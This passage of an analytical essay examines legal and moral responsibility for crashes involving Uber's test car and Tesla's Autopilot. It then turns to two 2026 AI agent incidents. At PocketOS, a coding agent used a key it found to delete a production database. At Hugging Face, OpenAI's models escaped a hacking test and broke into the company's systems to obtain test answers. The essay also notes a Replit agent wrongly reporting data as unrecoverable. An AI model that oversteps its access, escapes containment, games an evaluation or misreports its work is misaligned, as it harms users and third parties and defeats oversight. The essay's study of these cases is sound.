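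The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo's product, but a track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed substantially before hitting it. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority, and left the Volvo system on.

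Matthias's argument depends on machines whose makers can neither control nor predict them, and the Uber car fits that description poorly. The faults the NTSB describes were rules that people had written and that they rewrote within months. Uber also had reason to expect jaywalkers. It trained its drivers on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies, some of them jaywalking, and drivers said they routinely met real jaywalkers on the road. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". If blame requires foreseeing only the kind of accident, somebody at Uber could have foreseen enough to be blamed for this one.

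### The driver and her employer

Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Investigators reviewed video from a camera facing her and found that she looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet connected to the driving software, but its records showed no input from her. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

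Uber banned drivers from using phones but did little to enforce the ban. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the driver-facing cameras, and usually only after somebody reported a possible breach. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

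Until the autumn of that year, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations filled that role but had no experience in safety management.

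The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's inadequate supervision of the testing. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission before they tested.

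This order puts the person nearest the crash first, but the NTSB addressed its six recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle officials and Uber. Even in those about inattentive drivers, it called on companies and governments to manage the risk.

### Who faced charges

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose attorney's office had worked with Uber. To avoid a conflict of interest, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. In March 2019 her office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to a letter quoted in Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. In the same letter, her office kept the case against the driver open. According to ABC15, Polk thought that the video of the collision probably did not accurately show what had happened, and recommended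 that an expert work out what Vasquez would or should have seen.

Polk cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety management. Those findings might not have changed her mind, because it is easier to prove that one driver looked away than to prove that a company committed a crime by having no safety department.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, a felony with a minimum sentence of a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, as Newsday (2023) reported, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea agreement would reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Prosecutors did not charge any programmers or managers.

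Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019). It also had to explain its conduct to the NTSB, which published its findings. In Bovens's terms, the company faced a good deal of accountability, but only Vasquez faced punishment.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in highly automated systems, the human operator can instead end up protecting the reputations of the technology and its makers. This happens partly because people still think the operator is in charge after designers have taken most of the control away.

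Vasquez's case only partly fits the idea. Prosecutors punished the person closest to the crash, and she had no part in several decisions that made it more likely. But the definition also requires that the person had little control, and Vasquez had working brakes and enough time to use them. The shore operator in Porter and colleagues' story, by contrast, had no working connection to the ship.

A weaker version of the idea fits Vasquez better. A company can give someone real control over a machine but design the job so that the person will probably fail at it eventually, and then remove whatever else might have caught the mistake. Uber had removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, and its own software relied on Vasquez to act. Whether Uber set her up to fail depends on how well people in general can do such a job.

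### How well people watch automation that rarely fails

People monitor automated systems badly, according to research the NTSB reviewed. They check a machine less carefully than they should, usually because it has worked well until then. Psychologists call this automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found it in 1993 in a simulation of industrial monitoring, and Metzger and Parasuraman found it in air traffic control in 2001. Investigators have also found it in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship.

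In this research, complacency is worse when the monitoring task is complex, and people miss more failures when failures are rare. As a machine improves, its supervisor therefore becomes less reliable, though the machine may still be safer overall. This matters for assigning blame because the company has less reason to count on the supervisor to catch the remaining failures.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's video checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The Tempe centre alone employed 254 drivers, but Uber checked rarely and mostly after someone reported a driver, so these figures cannot show how common the problem was. They do show that Vasquez was not the only driver to break the rule, and that Uber knew about the problem before the crash.

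None of this fully excuses her. Research on complacency explains why attention drifts during an uneventful drive, but she chose to start a television show before setting off, and other drivers with the same dull job left their phones alone. The NTSB describes her behaviour both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions may be right, because after 73 trips without an accident, many people would be tempted to think that looking away was safe. The research seems to lessen her blame somewhat and add considerably to Uber's, because the company could have read it.

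Uber's changes after the crash suggest that it could have made the safety driver's job easier to do well. It went back to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. It also installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Laws that require human oversight of AI, as the European Union's does for high-risk systems, will achieve little if companies only appoint someone to watch the system and do nothing more.

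### The case against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a year after Herzberg's death, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. Despite its name, Autopilot only assists the driver, who is supposed to watch the road throughout. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

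Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in the course of defending the company:

- a geofence, to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like the one where the crash happened
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
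- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

Florida courts have two tests for a defective product. A product fails the first if it is less safe than ordinary buyers would expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could foresee. It fails the second if the maker could have reduced foreseeable risks with a reasonable alternative design and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Both tests account for foreseeable misuse. If Tesla could foresee that drivers would stop watching the road, McGee's inattention was part of the case against Tesla as well as McGee.

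Before the trial, the judge ruled that a jury could reasonably find for the plaintiffs on either test. One reason, according to the defence law firm WSHB, was that drivers could switch the system on in conditions it was not designed for. Tesla's advertising also weakened its position. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the ruling mentions a 2016 commercial which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The footage was later found to be staged. A company that advertises its product this way should expect customers to stop paying attention.

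### How the jury divided the fault

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026) and McGee responsible for the rest. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and awarded another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to a news report reprinted by Cases of Note (2025).

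| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All compensatory damages | | $129.0 million |
| McGee's share | 67% of $129 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | Tesla only | $200.0 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla's $42.6 million consists of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The fault percentages do not reduce the punitive damages, which are for Tesla's own conduct. Tesla therefore owes nearly three-quarters of the $329 million the jury awarded, even though it bears a third of the fault.

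Dividing fault by percentage is one answer to the problem of many hands, because a jury does not have to pick a single culprit. But the percentages are less precise than they look, because nobody can measure fault. This jury had to compare a man's decision to reach for his phone with a company's decisions about software and advertising. Another jury might reasonably have assigned Tesla 20% or 50% of the fault, and each percentage point changed its share of the compensatory damages by $1.29 million.

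Splitting damages this way can also leave victims without full compensation. Tesla owes none of McGee's $86.4 million share, and few drivers could pay that much. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. This would avoid the problem if that party had to pay in full, and it would also make Tesla pay for the share of the harm that the jury blamed on McGee.

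### The appeal

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and it was still undecided in late 2026.

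The Chamber argues in its brief that McGee caused the crash. He was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The plaintiffs could not name any car on sale in 2019 that would have prevented the accident, and the three missing features were not standard in the industry. Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane might also have made cars brake for no reason and cause other crashes. The Chamber warns that companies will stop adding safety technology if each new feature exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more.

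The argument about braking is serious, and Uber gave the same reason for its one-second delay. The argument from industry custom is weaker, because by April 2019 Uber's test fleet already had versions of the other two features. Drivers could engage its software only on routes that Uber had mapped, and new cameras detected when they looked away. The technology therefore existed, though a small fleet on a few mapped routes is very different from cars sold across the country, and a chime that sounds after several seconds might have come too late for McGee. Tesla had also been warned well before McGee's crash. After a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention.

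Other critics focus on the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver mainly responsible. That finding does not rule out punishment, because a company can act recklessly and still be the smaller cause of a crash. The Chamber argues more convincingly that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product met all industry standards. The appeals court will have to decide whether Florida law contains that rule and whether Tesla's car met those standards.

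Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment. Failing that, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in all.

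### Supervisors who deserve blame

Some supervisors behave badly, which complicates the argument that companies use them as scapegoats. Vasquez broke a rule that she knew about. McGee took his eyes off the road at 62 miles per hour, and the jury assigned him twice as much of the fault as Tesla. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a clearer example, in which a driver in Texas pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. If the car accelerated because the driver pressed the pedal, Tesla may not be responsible for the crash.

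Blaming the supervisor does not require excusing the company, though. Shares of damages have to add up to 100% because victims should be compensated only once, but shares of blame do not. If a gun's owner leaves it loaded on a playground and a teenager fires it at a passer-by, the teenager's guilt does not make the owner any less careless. Vasquez could deserve all the blame the court gave her, and managers at Uber could also deserve blame that no court considered.

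A supervisor deserves blame for a failure only if they had enough time to act, could see what was going wrong and had controls that worked. The job must also be one that an ordinary, conscientious person could keep doing properly for a whole shift. Vasquez met the first three conditions. The fourth is doubtful, but it matters less in her case because she was not trying to do the job conscientiously. A driver who had kept the phone in a bag and watched the road, but failed to notice Herzberg after an hour of seeing nothing, would have had a much better defence.

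### When responsibility moves past the supervisor

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and the jury ordered Tesla to pay, but the cases differed in whose conduct a court judged. One explanation is that the prosecutors and the jury had to answer different questions. The prosecutors in Arizona had to decide whether a particular defendant had committed a crime, and Vasquez's phone records let them make a case without asking why Uber had relied on her alone. The jury in Miami had to decide whether a product was reasonably safe for the people likely to use it, so it had to look at the company's choices.

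Someone also has to be willing to pursue the company. Investigating software design and years of advertising is expensive, but the prospect of a large award gave the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Tesla case a reason to do it. In the Uber case, Polk's office agreed only to review whether to file charges.

IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes the Tesla verdict as the one exception to the company's habit of settling fatal Autopilot cases shortly before trial. In one of the settled cases, a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim to go ahead. Tesla then settled on confidential terms, so no jury heard the evidence. Families who settle may get their money sooner and with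 less risk, but the company does not have to explain itself in public.

In both crashes, a person at the wheel was supposed to be watching, so prosecutors and defence lawyers could blame that person. When a car has no such person, only the companies behind it are left to blame. The United Kingdom has already passed a law that protects users of self-driving cars from prosecution for how the car drives.

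## Two 2026 incidents in which AI agents went beyond their task: PocketOS and Hugging Face

AI agents often work without human supervision. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small company's main database during a routine task. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had asked for either result. Four companies contributed to the first incident, and little more than one to the second. Comparing them helps separate the problems caused by a long supply chain from those caused by an unpredictable agent.

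### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of his customers could not operate without it. On 24 April 2026, the company was using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs code.

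The agent was working in a test copy of the service when it ran into a problem with its login details. According to a post on bubbles.town, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access key it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key for adding and removing web domains, but the key also worked for deleting live data, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, because Railway stored them on the volume itself.

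PocketOS had to restore from a three-month-old copy, and its customers started a weekend without their recent reservations. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later recovered the lost data from separate disaster backups.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data and published the answer as a written confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution, because part of the story rests on the chatbot's own account. When a language model explains its behaviour, it generates new text, which may not match the actual cause. In a similar case in July 2025, an agent made by Replit, another coding company, deleted a live database that the investor Jason Lemkin was using, although he had instructed it to change nothing. The agent wrongly wrote that the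 data could not be recovered, but Lemkin got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

Calling the agent's answer a confession also makes the agent sound like the culprit. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, similarly attributes the harm to "the AI agent's autonomous decision". That phrase accurately describes the last step, but people at four companies had made the earlier steps possible.

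### What each company could have prevented

| Company | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | The agent's task, the files within its reach, its own spare copies | Store the key elsewhere; keep a recent backup with another provider |
| Cursor, the maker of the coding tool | Which commands the agent can run without approval | Make the agent wait for a person before it deletes anything |
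| Anthropic, the model developer | How the model tends to respond to an obstacle | Train the model to stop and ask before it uses a key nobody gave it |
| Railway, the cloud provider | What each key permits, how deletion works, where backups sit | Limit the key to domains; delay deletions; store backups separately |

Crane directed most of his anger at his suppliers. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database quotes him warning of "systemic failures" at AI and cloud companies. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, however, attributed the loss partly to PocketOS's decision to give an AI agent access to the live service. That seems a little harsh, because the agent was assigned to work in the test copy and nobody at PocketOS had realised what the key could do. But PocketOS did leave the key where the agent could find it, and its latest separate backup was three months old.

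Railway was probably best placed to prevent the loss. Changing its keys or deletion process would have protected every customer from both agents and careless employees. Delaying deletions by a day would have given a person time to cancel them. A confirmation prompt might not have been enough, since an agent can often confirm its own request. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded publicly and helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). The quick recovery suggests that Railway could have offered better protection beforehand.

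Cursor's and Anthropic's responsibility is harder to judge. A tool that asks permission before every command would be safer but much slower, and users who get hundreds of requests a day tend to approve them without reading. Asking only before deletions is a reasonable compromise, although the software must recognise every command that deletes something. Anthropic can make a model less likely to use a key it finds without being told to, but it cannot know what the key gives access to or whether backups exist.

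Nobody watching the agent could reasonably have stopped it in nine seconds. Whoever was supervising it at PocketOS therefore had a better excuse than Rafaela Vasquez, whose Uber car had working brakes and who would have had several seconds of warning if she had been looking. Any blame at PocketOS is for the earlier decisions about keys and backups.

The rental firms had paid PocketOS, so they would naturally complain to PocketOS about their losses, and PocketOS would have to recover the money from its own suppliers. But software companies' standard terms usually limit what they will pay, and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between businesses that could have dealt with the risk in a contract. A small company can therefore owe its customers more than it can recover from the larger companies it depends on.

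### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agent had reached some internal datasets and several sets of login credentials, but the company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with the public models. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside investigators, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access keys. The company did not know who was behind the agent or which model the agent used.

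Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in computer systems. To measure the most they could do, it had left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but they got out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

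OpenAI took the prototype out of use and tightened its controls, which it said would slow its research. It also found that the models had entered four accounts on other services during the incident, and said it would notify the owners. Hugging Face apologised to its users for any disruption. In its statement, OpenAI thanked Hugging Face for its collaboration but did not apologise.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events for their investigation. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff had to run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. The attacking models had no such restrictions.

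### One company in nearly every role

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and supervisor, having built the models, chosen the test, switched off the safeguards and taken charge of monitoring. Another firm had supplied software with an unknown flaw, and Hugging Face later closed weaknesses in its own defences, but neither had any say in whether the test went ahead. The problem of many hands hardly arises between companies here, though it may still arise inside OpenAI, where different people presumably designed, approved and monitored the test.

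The case therefore fits poorly with one recent account of ownerless AI. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a framework by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard that borrows from medieval English animal law. It compares a low-risk system with a clear owner to a Pomeranian, and a dangerous one with an owner to a pit bull. A low-risk system that nobody owns is a fox, tolerated but hard to control, and a dangerous system with no accountable owner is a wolf. Farrar treats the Hugging Face intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario. However, OpenAI owned these models and could shut them down, so the pit bull seems a better comparison. The models were out of control over a weekend, but their ownership was clear once OpenAI had come forward.

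Until then, nobody outside OpenAI knew whom to hold responsible. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion without identifying its source, and OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity. A less forthcoming company might have kept quiet. Victims who cannot find out whose agent did the damage cannot benefit from a rule about who must pay, however clear it is.

After the announcement, OpenAI had to explain itself, mostly to people it had chosen. It reported to its Safety and Security Committee and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. When Hugging Face released a 23-page report in late July, OpenAI had published only a short update and promised more. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI heavily to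 give its side. Publicity can damage a company's reputation, so this was accountability of a sort in Mark Bovens's sense. But these outsiders could not order OpenAI to change its tests or compensate anyone.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the intrusion when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, but it is not clear that the bill would have helped. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut down powerful models. However, its duty to report incidents covers only a short list of serious events and exempts those that happen during structured testing. The intrusion began in a structured test, so it could fall outside that duty. This may be because the bill was drafted before both companies' announcements.

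### Why hacking law fits badly

The law would be fairly clear if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, argues that nobody can yet say as clearly who is liable when an autonomous agent does it. She notes that Anthropic's models had also got out of tests and breached other organisations.

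Hacking crimes generally require intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff wanted their models to attack the targets in the test, but there is no sign that anyone wanted them to attack Hugging Face. A court can treat an employee's intention as the company's own, but a model is not a legal person and has no intention the law recognises.

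Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But guilt depends more on whether anybody meant to get in than on malice. A curious teenager who breaks into a bank's computers just to look around can still be guilty. The same difficulty affects private lawsuits under the US statute, since the victim must show that the defendant broke it.

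Prosecuting anyone over PocketOS would be even harder. Nobody intended to delete the database, and the agent was working for the company whose data it destroyed.

Legislators could create an offence with a lower threshold. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators in September 2026 to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. An offence of recklessly testing a dangerous model would not require anyone to have wanted an intrusion. US food and drug law goes further by letting prosecutors charge executives who had the power to prevent a violation, even if they did not know about it. Matthias would call that unfair to the executives.

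### How negligence leaves some harm unpaid

To prove negligence, Hugging Face would have to show, like the families in the accident at sea, that carelessness caused its loss. It would not have to show intent.

There is a serious argument that OpenAI was careless. It was testing how well its models could break into computers, with the usual safeguards off, so it could have foreseen that they might break out. By its own account, the models used a great deal of computing power looking for a way onto the internet, which might have given an alert supervisor time to notice. OpenAI can reply that it had isolated the test, that the models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, and that safeguards against hacking would have defeated the test's purpose. Its monitoring is harder to defend than the missing safeguards, and OpenAI itself said it needed to strengthen that monitoring. However, US courts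 generally do not let a victim use later improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might then hesitate to make them.

There is no established standard for testing a model that can hack, so a court would have to decide what a reasonably careful laboratory would have done in July 2026. It would rely heavily on evidence that OpenAI holds. The standard will probably become stricter with time, because after two companies' models have escaped from tests, a third company could hardly claim that it didn't foresee an escape.

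Even a careful developer may cause harm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. An invented example shows why it may not be. Suppose a developer runs hacking tests for a year and an escape would cost outsiders $50 million. The developer has three options.

| | No precautions | Basic precautions | Basic and extra precautions |
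|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | $0 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Chance of an escape | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Average harm to outsiders | $5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Total cost | $5 million | $2 million | $4.5 million |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. The basic precautions cost $1 million and prevent $4 million of harm, so a careful developer takes them. The extra ones cost another $3 million and prevent only half a million, so skipping them is reasonable. (Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it captures the idea that reasonable care has a limit.)

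Now suppose the developer takes the basic precautions, but the harm that had a 2% chance of happening still occurs and outsiders lose $50 million. Under negligence the developer owes them nothing, because it did what a reasonable developer should, while under strict liability it owes them the full amount.

Strict liability moves the loss from people who had no part in the test to the developer that chose to run it. It does not close the responsibility gap, because the developer still does not deserve blame.

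### The case for strict liability

Fairness to bystanders is the simplest reason. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test and stood to gain little from it. It had to rebuild machines and investigate the break-in, and its users had to replace their keys. If a test is worth running, the company that benefits should be able to pay for the accidents the test causes.

Strict liability also spares victims an investigation they may be unable to carry out. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with AI risks, would let victims of catastrophic harm recover money without proving negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. Without such a law, a victim needs internal records and experts who can explain what the laboratory should have done differently. Courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls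 from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, but only if such accidents do not normally happen without carelessness. Nobody yet has enough experience of escaping models to know whether this is true of them.

A further reason is that strict liability can change whether the developer runs the tests at all. In the example, it would not change the developer's precautions, because the basic ones are still the cheapest option when the developer also pays for the harm. But suppose the tests are worth $1.5 million to the developer. Under negligence, it spends $1 million on precautions and keeps $500,000, while outsiders bear an average loss of $1 million. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for both, an average of $2 million, so it cancels the tests. If nobody else benefits from them, cancelling is better, because their total cost is more than the $1.5 million they are worth.

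SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable only when they failed to take precautions listed in the law. The Institute for Law & AI argued that legislators cannot be confident that such a list is adequate, because AI safety remains an unsolved technical problem. A developer who must pay for any harm has a reason to look for precautions that nobody has thought of. This argument is stronger for AI than for lifts or bridges, where engineers already know most of the useful precautions.

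American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with explosives. Hacking tests on powerful models are dangerous in the same way. But the rule, as usually stated, applies to risks of physical harm, which stolen data and lost bookings are not. Extending it to incidents like these would probably require a new law.

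### Innovation, insurance and other objections

The main objection to strict liability is that it would stop useful work. Suppose the tests in the example also help other companies repair their defences, which is worth another $1 million to the public. The benefits now total $2.5 million against costs of $2 million, so the tests are worth running. The developer still cancels them, because it pays for all the harm but collects only $1.5 million of the benefit. OpenAI says it runs such tests to learn what its models can do and help defenders prepare. Governments could solve the funding problem by subsidising useful tests, but they would have to work out which tests deserve a subsidy.

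Critics also object to holding developers responsible for what they cannot control. *The Wrong Fix*, by the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, argues that New York's RAISE Act would make developers answer for other people's use of their models, and compares this to holding Ford responsible whenever a criminal misuses a car. The comparison has some force in a case like PocketOS, where three other companies stood between Anthropic's model and the lost data, but almost none in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was using its own models.

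Careful companies may feel that strict liability gives them no credit, because records of careful work would not excuse them, although the work itself would still make accidents rarer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) favours a duty of care backed by thorough documentation. Drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, it argues that transparency reduces responsible developers' exposure to claims. Victims may also take less care if somebody else always pays. PocketOS should still have a reason to keep a recent backup, and a law can preserve it by reducing compensation for careless victims.

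Strict liability could discourage companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI came forward when doing so had no obvious financial cost. A company that would automatically owe $50 million has a strong motive to say nothing, especially if the victim cannot trace the attack. Strict liability for hidden harms therefore works only alongside a duty to report them, with penalties large enough that a company would expect to lose more by staying silent than by reporting.

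Insurance could reduce several of these problems. An insurer would charge the developer in the example at least $1 million a year, plus costs and profit, and could offer a discount for better precautions. The developer would then face a steady expense instead of a rare disaster. Under a negligence rule, Hugging Face and every other possible victim would have to insure themselves against tests they know nothing about, and their insurers could not inspect the laboratory.

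But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and they have few for AI agents. They also rely on most customers not making claims in the same year, and a fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Large AI companies might be able to cover such losses themselves, while smaller ones might not find an insurer.

A developer without insurance may have too little money for the threat of liability to make it take precautions. Suppose the developer in the example has only $10 million to lose. Without precautions, it faces a 10% chance of losing everything, for an average cost of $1 million. With the basic precautions, it spends $1 million and still faces a 2% chance of losing everything, for an average cost of $1.2 million, so skipping them is cheaper. Many countries avoid this problem with nuclear power stations by making the operator strictly liable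 and requiring it to hold insurance or other funds, often up to a fixed limit.

On balance, the argument for strict liability is strongest when a developer's own tests harm outsiders, because the developer controls nearly everything, the victim can do almost nothing to prevent the harm, and no user's choices contribute to it. The argument is weaker for products like Cursor, where several companies and the customer could each have prevented the loss. A rule that splits the cost among them seems fairer there, provided the victim does not have to work out each share before being paid.

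### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

Legislators have proposed several ways to divide these costs. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill covers only catastrophic harm. It would put all liability on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, exempt deployers and users, and void any contract that shifted liability to them. Neither PocketOS nor Hugging Face suffered harm on that scale. For less extreme cases, a second model bill from the institute would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. A victim could collect the full sum from any one of them, and the companies would settle their shares afterwards. Under such a rule, the victims of the Tesla crash in Key Largo could have collected George McGee's share from Tesla.

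A Senate Judiciary Committee document says that the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, would not prevent companies from innovating. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, takes nearly the opposite approach. VentureBeat reported that it would shield developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models and known failures, while doctors and lawyers who use AI would remain liable to their clients. Developers who acted recklessly or fell behind on updates would lose the shield. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026 to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. European politicians are also debating liability after the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that the debate extends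 to harm done during testing.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act deals most directly with the Hugging Face incident. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs complaining that companies write their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments". A discussion draft followed in early December. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

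That description fits the Hugging Face intrusion almost exactly. OpenAI's models carried it out without OpenAI intending it, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. The victim would not have to find a human who meant to break in. PocketOS is a harder case, because it chose to use the agent and so might not count as a third party, although its rental customers might. Anthropic would then be the obvious defendant as the model's developer, even though Railway could have prevented the loss more easily. If the final text lets developers defend themselves by proving that they took reasonable care, the unlucky but careful developer in the example would again owe nothing.

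The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. OpenAI would then have had to satisfy officials it had not chosen. The evaluators would need to be careful, since OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation. The Commerce Secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and states could pass stronger laws.

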